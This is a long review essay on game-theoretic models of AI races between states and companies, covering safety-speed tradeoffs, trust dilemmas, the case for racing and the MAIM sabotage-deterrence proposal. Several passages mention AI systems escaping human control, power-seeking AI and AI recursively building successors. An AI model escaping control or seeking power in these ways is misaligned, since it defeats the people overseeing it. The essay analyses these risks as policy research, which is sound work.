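Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model so that a state can also win through luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 2, a lead of 0.1 wins 55 per cent of the time, and if m is 10 it wins 73 per cent of the time.

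Decisiveness (m) has a large effect on safety, because states gain little by cutting corners when m is low and luck largely decides the race. When two states know that they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity. With enmity at 0.9, they take no risk if m is 2, but accept a 56 per cent chance of disaster if m is 5 and a 78 per cent chance if m is 10.

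States that learn each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart or abandon caution if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, with m above about 6 in their main illustration. They suggest that openness helps early in a technology's development, when nobody is sure what will work, and becomes more dangerous near the end.

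The first atomic bomb fits this pattern fairly well. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 American and British officials were much surer that they could build a bomb. That summer the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, and the government went ahead with the Trinity test in 1945 even though some physicists were still worried. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, so enmity rose at the same time as decisiveness, which weakens the example.

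The missile example is weaker. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up, as the model predicts for a state that thinks it is behind but can't be sure. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles, compared with its own 40. According to the model, such a large and well-known gap should have calmed the race, but the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The number of missiles is also weak evidence of how carefully either country built them.

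Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser as well as the winner can cause a disaster, for example by testing a dangerous pathogen. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious. Safety can fall by 45 per cent if both states contribute equally to the danger, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its own capability. Such races seem closer to AI than ones in which only the winner's system matters, since companies in several countries already run powerful models before anybody has won.

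### Leaders, laggards and safer technology

States can also wait, and they may learn to use a technology safely in the meantime. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this with two states and three levels of knowledge, the third of which makes the technology safe. In each period a state may learn more. It can hold off, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or, once it has reached the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying may win the contest, cause a disaster for both states or do neither, in which case the race continues.

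Making the technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, each state has a 25 per cent chance of learning more in each period, and the cautious version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster. The table shows what happens when one state starts a level ahead and both settle on the least dangerous equilibrium. The overall risks are calculated from the model using the example's numbers.

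| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and deploy the cautious version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the cautious version, and both deploy the powerful one if the laggard catches up | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 17% |
| Just over 5% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 5% |

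Safety research that lowers the risk of the powerful version from 22 to 16 per cent therefore quadruples the overall danger, because both states then stop waiting. Even if that version became almost as safe as the cautious one, the overall danger would remain slightly above its original level. Stafford and colleagues see a possible parallel in autonomous weapons. Governments have been reluctant to deploy them partly for fear of terrible mistakes, and a modest improvement might overcome that reluctance while the weapons were still dangerous.

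This is a poor argument against safety research in general. The sharp jumps arise partly because the model has only three levels of knowledge, and the effect is weaker between bitter rivals. If two states are already deploying the most powerful technology they have, making it safer reduces the danger. The argument is stronger when both states are still holding a technology back. In that case, it may be better for researchers to withhold a partial improvement until they have a large one.

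Whether a close race is more dangerous depends on what the laggard would do if it stayed behind. Suppose it is almost certain to lose if it waits. By deploying now, it has a chance w of winning and a chance d of causing a disaster, and otherwise loses as before. If losing costs e and a disaster costs 1, the gamble is worth taking when

e(w + d) > d.

With w at 33 per cent and d at 17 per cent, a laggard gambles if e is above 0.34. If its technology is weak enough that w is 5 per cent, it gives up unless e is above 0.77. A laggard that catches up can often get the same performance from a version it understands better, which lowers d from 17 per cent to perhaps 5. So the most dangerous rival is one that badly wants to avoid losing, is capable enough to have a chance, and is too far behind to win carefully. A leader facing such a rival may also hurry, to end the race before the rival causes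 a disaster.

This seems to contradict the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which, if everyone knows who is ahead, the closest races are the most dangerous. But nobody learns anything by waiting there, so a state that draws level has no reason to become more careful. For AI, much depends on whether an extra year of research would make systems noticeably safer, and whether a government would have that year before its rival moved.

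If Stafford and colleagues are right, other countries could sometimes make the world safer by helping a laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They are wary of both policies and would rather reduce enmity. Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a related bargain, in which leaders share technology with countries that agree not to race. China's models trail American ones by about seven months, but it clearly has the skill to compete. China would be a dangerous laggard in this sense if its government thought losing the race would be a catastrophe, but there is little sign so far that it is racing for superintelligence.

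### Whether people respond to risk like this

These models assume that players weigh the chance of disaster carefully. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar setup on people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which paid more and moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also built up a risk of a setback for any player who won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

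The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that cautious people would play more safely than others. The data supported neither prediction. The rival's most recent choice mattered more. In an analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, as Stafford and colleagues would expect of a laggard.

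The evidence about falling behind is less solid than the paper's title suggests. The researchers looked for it only after their original predictions had failed, and in the full analysis it was statistically significant only when they took account of each player's first move. The setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a danger to everyone. But it gives some reason to doubt that leaders would adjust their behaviour smoothly as the risk rose, which all the formulas above require.

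### What the models leave out

In most of these models the players know how dangerous their choices are. Real governments would have to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened, and the government with the most optimistic estimate would be the most likely to go ahead. Suppose the true risk is 20 per cent, and each country's experts make an honest estimate that is typically off by about 10 percentage points. On average, the lowest estimate would be about 14 per cent with two countries and about 8 per cent with five. So even without bias, the most optimistic government could badly underestimate the risk and expose the world to it. Dafoe thinks bias is likely too, since organisations tend to see their own conduct as safer than that of their rivals. Each may then cut more corners because it overestimates how reckless the others are.

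Governments can also misjudge the race itself. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to look into nuclear weapons, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Dafoe recalls a joke among economists that the way to raise $100 is to auction $10 and make all bidders pay what they bid, because some people don't see the problem until they have already bid. States would be in an AI race for the first time, with no chance to practice.

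Hidden behaviour makes restraint harder. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of a rival's capability can make a race safer, but in their model each team makes a single choice and never has to keep a promise. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two companies change speed at any time. In their model a low risk of disaster leads to permanent racing and a high risk rules it out. Restraint becomes harder to sustain when a company can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. (Other models disagree about how far fear of disaster restrains a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that self-interest could favour a moratorium, while *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) doubts that even an enormous shared danger would prevent early deployment.)

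Pride can make losing seem worse than it materially is. From 1964 to 1966 the United States spent more than 4 per cent of its federal budget on NASA to beat the Soviet Union in space, even though coming second would hardly have threatened its security. Leaders may also have more to lose than their countries. Suppose coming second would be a loss of 0.3 for a country, on the scale where a disaster is a loss of 1, but a loss of 0.9 for its ruler, who would fall from power. The threshold in the laggard's gamble above is 0.34, so the country would be better off waiting, but the ruler would gamble.

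Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters, since they tend to do more to limit casualties in war. In their model, though, a democracy takes more safety risks when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. They don't test whether democracies have been more careful with dangerous technologies, and at least one case, the Trinity test, fits poorly with that idea.

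Private companies do most AI development, so a state isn't a single player either. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing companies in one country. If they race, they go from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4 per cent. If every company devoted a quarter of its computing power to safety instead of a twentieth, but kept racing, the chance would still be 54 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that racing companies go at that speed. The model is therefore not evidence that they would race so fast. It is more useful for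 comparing policies, and its results suggest that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three.

A government could impose such a rule at home, but foreign rivals would remain free to race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a leading country whose rival is six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less to copy. But some rules that slow the leader and reduce the danger from its own AI, such as a monthly limit on risk, raise the danger for the world. They slow the leader mostly towards the end of the race, which lets a less careful rival catch up just as AI becomes most dangerous.

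## Whether a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose

Researchers who model the tradeoff between safety and speed usually assume that winning an AI race would be very valuable, and then estimate how much danger states would accept to win. Several researchers argue that whatever would make superintelligence so valuable would also make the race for it too dangerous to enter. Others doubt that winning would be worth so much.

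### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expects superintelligence to give a military advantage comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his claim that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". If that is right, a democracy cannot let an authoritarian rival build it first. Aschenbrenner also argues that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous moment and make its systems safe.

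The American government has adopted the goal, if not the whole argument for it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) trace this position to four assumptions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. Supporters assume that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it would give a state a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on which state controls it, and that some rival is racing to build it or soon will be.

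Supporters of racing also argue that slowing AI down would slow safety research, because researchers can study the dangers of very capable systems only once such systems exist, and may need their help to make later ones safe. They add that if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one. Because the argument for racing appeals only to national self-interest, it gives China the same reason to race.

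### How the prize creates the danger

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, and try to show that this counts against racing. Superintelligence could be decisive only if it arrived as a sudden jump, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement, and only if it could overcome nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed rival that believed both conditions would be met would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might risk a limited attack on data centres and chip factories before the project was finished.

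In their view, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three cases. China might not have realised what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The project might stay secret, but it would be hard to hide the enormous data centres and the amount of electricity it would need. Or China might prefer to compete because it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety work. Spying creates a similar problem, because the United States loses its lead if China can steal its models, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

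This argument is strong against anyone who is certain that superintelligence would be decisive, but weaker against governments that only half believe it. A government can take superintelligence seriously enough to spend heavily on AI but not seriously enough to bomb a nuclear power's data centres. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them careless about safety but also less likely to start a preventive war.

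The same premise implies that losing control of AI would be both worse and more likely. A system able to defeat every rival's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it. A sudden jump in capability would leave little time to find out whether the old methods of control still worked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Even if safety research depends on capable models, less of it gets done at each level of capability. A company that raced might hire more safety researchers, but competition gives it a reason to assign them to capabilities work instead. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose most of their value if developers feel unable to stop when they find it.

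The remaining danger Katzke and Futerman describe is domestic. Whoever controlled a decisive superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over China. A race demands speed and secrecy, which leave little room for democratic oversight. People who want to race in order to protect democracy would therefore have to explain how Congress or the courts could restrain whoever controlled the system.

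Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" of losing the race, setting off a war and losing control of AI. States faced the risks of defeat and war in earlier arms races, but the risk of losing control is new. They write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with a hierarchy it dominated, but an AI that escaped human control might dominate it instead. Nobody knows how likely that is, though in a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

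### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p should hold back when 10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p), that is, when p is at least 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

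In another of their examples, however, the United States chooses to build superintelligence. It believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that China is 20 per cent likely to build one if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent confident that China would do the same. Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification "could be far from perfect" depends on payoffs like those in their first example. Inspectors might easily provide 11 per cent confidence but struggle to provide 90 per cent.

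Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a trust dilemma. This is their final decision matrix, with state A's payoff first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

They build it up in stages from a prisoner's dilemma that represents the case for racing. The confidence figures below follow from their payoffs.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | A state races alone | Both race | A state holds back alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
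|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Racing raises the risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

Most of their paper concerns the dangers of racing and the doubts about a decisive advantage. But even after they adjust the matrix for both, racing is still at least as good as holding back, whatever the rival does. They get a trust dilemma only by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. That change alone would turn the original prisoner's dilemma into a game in which 67 per cent confidence that the rival will hold back justifies doing the same. They justify the higher value by saying that cooperation could reduce the dangers of AI and the tension between states. Their conclusion therefore depends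 on assuming that cooperation would work well, which is much of what supporters of racing deny.

However, their case is better than their matrix makes it look. They lower the payoff for racing to reflect catastrophic risk only when both states race, but a state racing alone could also lose control of its AI or provoke an attack. If they had cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2 for this reason, they could have left mutual restraint at 3, and a state would need to be 50 per cent confident of the other's restraint to hold back itself. They warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, but even the order depends on whether a state prefers a safe world where nobody has superintelligence to a dangerous one where it alone does.

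Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a state's own choice affects its rival's. If the United States races, Chinese leaders are more likely to conclude that they must too. A state that does not race can also try to stop its rival by means such as agreements or threats of sabotage.

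### Whether a lead would be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a state's power over its rivals may depend more on the width of its lead in AI than on reaching a particular level, as supporters of racing tend to imagine. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals could stay close by hacking the leading AI companies. On a common five-level security scale, only companies at the top level could keep out the best-resourced state hackers, and most experts put the leading companies at level two or three. Military power also requires large numbers of weapons, which factories may take years to build even if AI designs them in a day.

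AI that rapidly improved itself could give its owners a wide lead before rivals had time to respond. But the faster it improved, the more likely its owners would be to lose control of it, in which case no state would have the advantage.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of five views of the race from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one essay, James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. He thinks AGI could provide neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence against its missiles. The nuclear power could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb, and the attacker could never test its whole plan in advance. In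 his view, even a state with a far larger economy and better conventional forces could not safely invade such a rival.

A rough calculation supports Fearon. Suppose an attack has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each of 600 warheads. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is only about 55 per cent, and a leader would have to trust the 99.9 per cent figure without testing it. But the outcomes may not be independent. An attack that disabled the enemy's command system could stop hundreds of warheads at once, and a superintelligence might be good at that sort of attack.

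Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon discounts superintelligence because nobody can clearly conceive of it. They argue that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it gives no reason to think a disarming strike is likely.

If Fearon is right, the case for racing is much weaker, because a state could come second and still use its nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Katzke and Futerman's warning about war is also much weaker, since a state that can still deter its rival has less reason to bomb the rival's data centres. The risk of losing control doesn't depend on whether nuclear deterrence survives, so it is the best reason for someone who accepts Fearon's view not to race. Fearon himself worries more that AGI will help small groups to make biological or chemical weapons and to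 turn societies against themselves, and a lead over China would do little to prevent either.

Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that governments act on what they believe about AI. A state might attack because it feared its rival would soon be capable of a disarming strike, even if no such strike was possible. So Fearon's argument can keep the peace only if leaders on both sides accept it.

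### How much risk makes restraint rational

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, presents the simplest of three recent models. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI, which is worth A to that country and B to the other. If they go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm c from loss of control, misuse and war.

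When its rival is cautious, a country that accelerates gains

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

and loses c. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, mutual caution is also an equilibrium. A country whose rival accelerates should always accelerate too, because it bears the cost c either way.

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so that accelerating gains a country 20, and that a catastrophe would cost each country 200, twice what coming first is worth. At a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the expected cost c is 20, which cancels the gain. At higher risks, a country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is at least 20/c.

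| Believed risk of catastrophe if anyone accelerates | Expected cost (c) | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | No level is enough |
| 10% | 20 | 100% |
| 15% | 30 | 67% |
| 20% | 40 | 50% |
| 50% | 100 | 20% |

Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country is as dangerous as two. Under that assumption, a country that is sure its rival won't hold back has no reason to do so itself, however high the risk. They acknowledge that a second reckless country might add to the danger, in which case a very worried country could have reason to hold back even if its rival doesn't.

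They also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and respond to any breach by accelerating for good. If the two paces bring the same returns in the meantime, mutual caution holds when

c > h(0.5 − x)(A − B),

where h is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With the figures above and h at 10 per cent, c has to exceed only 2, which corresponds to a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. A country that cheats probably won't reach AGI before its rival responds, so it gains little. With h at 50 per cent, the necessary risk rises to 5 per cent, and if AGI is certain to arrive in the next round, it is back at 10. An agreement that both countries had kept for years could therefore fail just as AGI came within reach.

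*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* separates a leading state from a lagging one and lets each race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let σ be the amount of luck in the race. A state whose rival pauses should also pause when

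C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))q − 1.

A state whose rival races should still pause when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)q − 1.

If two equal states are in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 when both pause. If one races while the other pauses, it wins 82 per cent of the time and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is 0.57 when C is 1, so the state races, and 0.45 when C is 2, so it pauses. A state will pause if its rival pauses when C is above about 1.6, but it will pause while its rival races only when C is above about 8.9. Between those two values, the states are in a trust dilemma.

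The 15 per cent risk is a judgement based on surveys in which researchers gave very different answers. If C is 1, meaning that a catastrophe is as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it, then by the same formula a joint pause is stable only if the risk is at least about 22 per cent. If C is 3, a risk of about 5 per cent is enough. A government that thinks a catastrophe would be much worse than a safe loss should therefore accept a joint pause even at a fairly low risk.

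A large lead changes the result in a way that matters for the United States. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. It should then pause once C reaches about 1.4, whatever the laggard does, but the laggard should join it only when C reaches about 3.6. Between those figures the laggard races while the leader pauses, which is what supporters of racing fear. Above 3.6 both pause, and neither needs to trust the other. Making the race depend more on luck also helps. For equal states, doubling σ halves the necessary C, from about 1.6 to 0.8. (The authors interpret σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, but in their formulas somebody always wins, so it really measures doubt about who.)

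Fudenberg and Koh think their model of two companies may also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate g, expressed as a fraction of top development speed. There is no danger until the more advanced company goes beyond what researchers know how to make safe. After that, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A company developing at full speed raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β.

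If the risk is constant at λ, both companies can agree to go no faster than safety research when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth each company gives up when both slow down. Constant racing stops being an equilibrium when λ exceeds (1 − g)α, the growth a company gives up by slowing down alone. Between these cutoffs, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what the companies expect of each other.

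One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, rescaled to yearly rates and simplified to a constant risk, has α at 10 per cent, β at 5 per cent and g at one half. Future profits lose 15 per cent of their value a year. The cutoffs are 2.5 and 5 per cent a year. With a disaster risk of 4.5 per cent a year, each company's prospects are worth about 8 years of current profits if both companies show restraint and about 6.9 if both race. Both prefer mutual restraint, but a company whose rival always races still does better to race. If faster safety research raises g to three-quarters, the cutoffs halve, and restraint becomes possible at lower levels of risk.

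Hidden progress matters most when the risk is close to the lower cutoff. At a risk of 4.5 per cent, restraint can last even if a company could hide its progress for about 12 years. At 3 per cent, the limit is less than two years, and at 2.6 per cent it is about four months. Inspectors would therefore have to detect hidden progress fastest when the risk was only just high enough to justify slowing down.

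In the model, if one company is ahead and both are to end up at a safe pace, the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing until they are level. Amodei has proposed that the United States slow down while keeping its lead over China, but the laggard in this model has little reason to accept those terms.

### When states disagree about the danger

The models in *A Prisoner's Dilemma* and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* both assume that the two states agree on the risk. If they disagree, the less worried government can in effect decide for both. In the RAND example, mutual restraint becomes rational at a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the United States puts the risk at 30 per cent and China puts it at 5, China will accelerate whatever the United States does. The United States will then accelerate too, although its own estimate is three times the threshold.

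Two governments may race even if both are worried about the danger. If each puts the risk at 20 per cent, it needs to be 50 per cent confident that the other will hold back before it does so itself. If each thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that the other takes the danger seriously, both race. Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty to need little enforcement, because rational governments would see that neither would gain by breaking it. This holds only if each government believes in the danger and knows that the other does too.

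Such a shared belief is hard to create. A state that is behind would benefit if its rival stopped, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and its rival has a reason to doubt its warnings. Experts cannot settle the matter either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites surveys in which researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5 per cent, while between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome that bad. A government could therefore find respectable support for a figure on either side of most of the thresholds above.

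The paper also cites evidence that people are becoming more worried. In one American poll, 64 per cent said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But most of the paper's evidence about governments comes from 2023 and 2024, before the United States made winning the race official policy.

### Whether a faster race could be safer

Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND and Perry World House collection that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how far a rival has got. Governments may then misjudge one another and overreact. She thinks a faster, more open race would shorten this period, and that AGI itself might help states predict events and avoid misunderstandings.

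Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in the same collection that speed is the main problem. He argues that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security, and that this becomes more dangerous as AI improves. He expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and to make it much easier to carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons.

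Kreps's argument works only if a faster race adds less danger than it removes. If each year of uncertainty carries a 1 per cent risk of war through miscalculation, shortening the period from ten years to five would cut the total risk from 9.6 to 4.9 per cent. A faster race would then be worthwhile only if it added less than about 5 percentage points to the chance of an accident or some other catastrophe. The models of safety and speed suggest that it could easily add more.

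Her argument also requires both speed and openness, which rarely go together. Companies and governments in a race have strong reasons to hide their progress, so more speed would probably bring less openness. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable. If rivals disagreed about what a new system could do, its arrival might not end the uncertainty. Still, Kreps's concern is a good reason to want more openness at any speed, and a problem for anyone who would slow AI down without finding out what rivals were doing.

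### What people did in simulation games

Katzke and Futerman support their warning about war with evidence from *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI. Teams play governments and leading AI companies, decide what to develop and how to deal with one another, and learn the results from facilitators. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues published an account based on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. Teams often made international agreements and then had trouble keeping them. States that were behind in the race regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. The researchers thought a lagging state would probably feel justified in attacking, because without a treaty protecting its independence it might see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence.

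The games show that people who have not read Katzke and Futerman can reach the same conclusion while playing a government. But the players risk nothing when they order an attack. Because the game is about AI that transforms the world, they also have little reason to doubt that the winner will be very powerful. Real leaders would have to weigh the possibility of a very powerful winner against the near certainty of retaliation. The account also relies on what facilitators noticed rather than on a comparison between groups playing under different rules.

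Fernández Domingos and Han did make such a comparison in their laboratory race, although it involved no weapons. Their results and these games both suggest that a laggard may become more dangerous as the leader pulls away, which weakens the case for racing.

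## The proposal to deter AI projects by threat of sabotage

If a state that is falling behind in AI might attack the leader's project, the leader has a reason not to race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) is built around this idea, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, and since every state would expect this, none would try. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, when the paper was published.

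### What the threat has to achieve

A rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival kept control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to disable a threatening project rather than wait for it to succeed. States would begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks, only if the project continued. This would give the target several chances to back down.

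*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, separates two claims that early critics had found hard to tell apart. One is a forecast that great powers will threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects anyway. The other is a recommendation that governments make this deterrence more stable by discussing red lines, leaving their AI projects open to attack and eventually letting rivals verify what they are doing.

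How reliable the sabotage has to be depends on the prize. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 to a state, winning a race alone is worth T, and successful sabotage leaves it with nothing. If rivals stop a lone racer with probability p, racing is worth T(1 − p), so the state should hold back when

p ≥ 1 − 3/T.

If T is 5, a 40 per cent chance of failure is enough to deter the project. The chance has to be 67 per cent if T is 9, and 94 per cent if T is 50. To stop the project, rivals have to notice it, decide to attack and then succeed. If each step is 80 per cent likely, the overall chance is only 51 per cent. Each step would have to be 98 per cent likely for the overall chance to reach 94 per cent. This is a difficulty for the proposal, because states have good reason to threaten sabotage only if superintelligence would be decisive, which is also when projects are hardest to deter.

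### Recognising a bid for superintelligence

Hendrycks proposes a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs carry out AI research with no human involvement. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tests this line against seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern red lines. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, rivals must be able to see when it crosses, and both sides must understand where the line is.

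Abecassis thinks a recursion would leave rivals very little time to respond, because the same AIs that write ordinary software could switch to designing their successors. Companies also automate their research gradually, so there may be no particular day on which they cross the line. Wildeford and Delaney raise the same problem, which strategists call salami slicing, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The problem has already arisen. By September 2026 Amodei was publicly worried that AI was helping to build its own successors, and no government treated that as grounds for an attack. Drawing the line earlier is also difficult, because developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can keep improving a model after training it.

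Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a government gives up very little by staying well away from that line, because it rarely needs to attack another country's power grid, whereas avoiding automated AI research by a similar margin would mean giving up much of what AI companies are competing for.

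Even if the line were clear, governments would struggle to tell whether a rival had crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that Hendrycks and colleagues underestimate how difficult it is to follow a rival's progress. A satellite can photograph a large data centre but can't show whether the AIs inside are answering customers or designing new models. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is attempting a recursion. Suppose also that spies would report an attempt 90 per cent of the time when there was one and 20 per cent of the time when there wasn't. Two in three reports of an attempt would then be false, so a government that acted on them would usually attack a project that had not crossed the line.

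Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to open their projects to inspection, so that nobody has to rely on spies. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't yet see. The state could threaten other targets until its rival allowed inspection, but that would amount to blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that security at most AI companies is so lax that well-resourced states can already learn a great deal. That may be true for now, though a company that expected sabotage would probably tighten its security.

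### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

Frontier AI depends on very large data centres that are hard to hide or move. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) describes one American site that draws an estimated 751 megawatts. It also reports that on 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, while debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused outages across the region. Iran later threatened a $30 billion AI data centre in the Emirates but did not attack it. These events leave little doubt that data centres are vulnerable, but they don't show that an attack could stop a national AI project, since Iran hit a few commercial sites in a war that had already begun.

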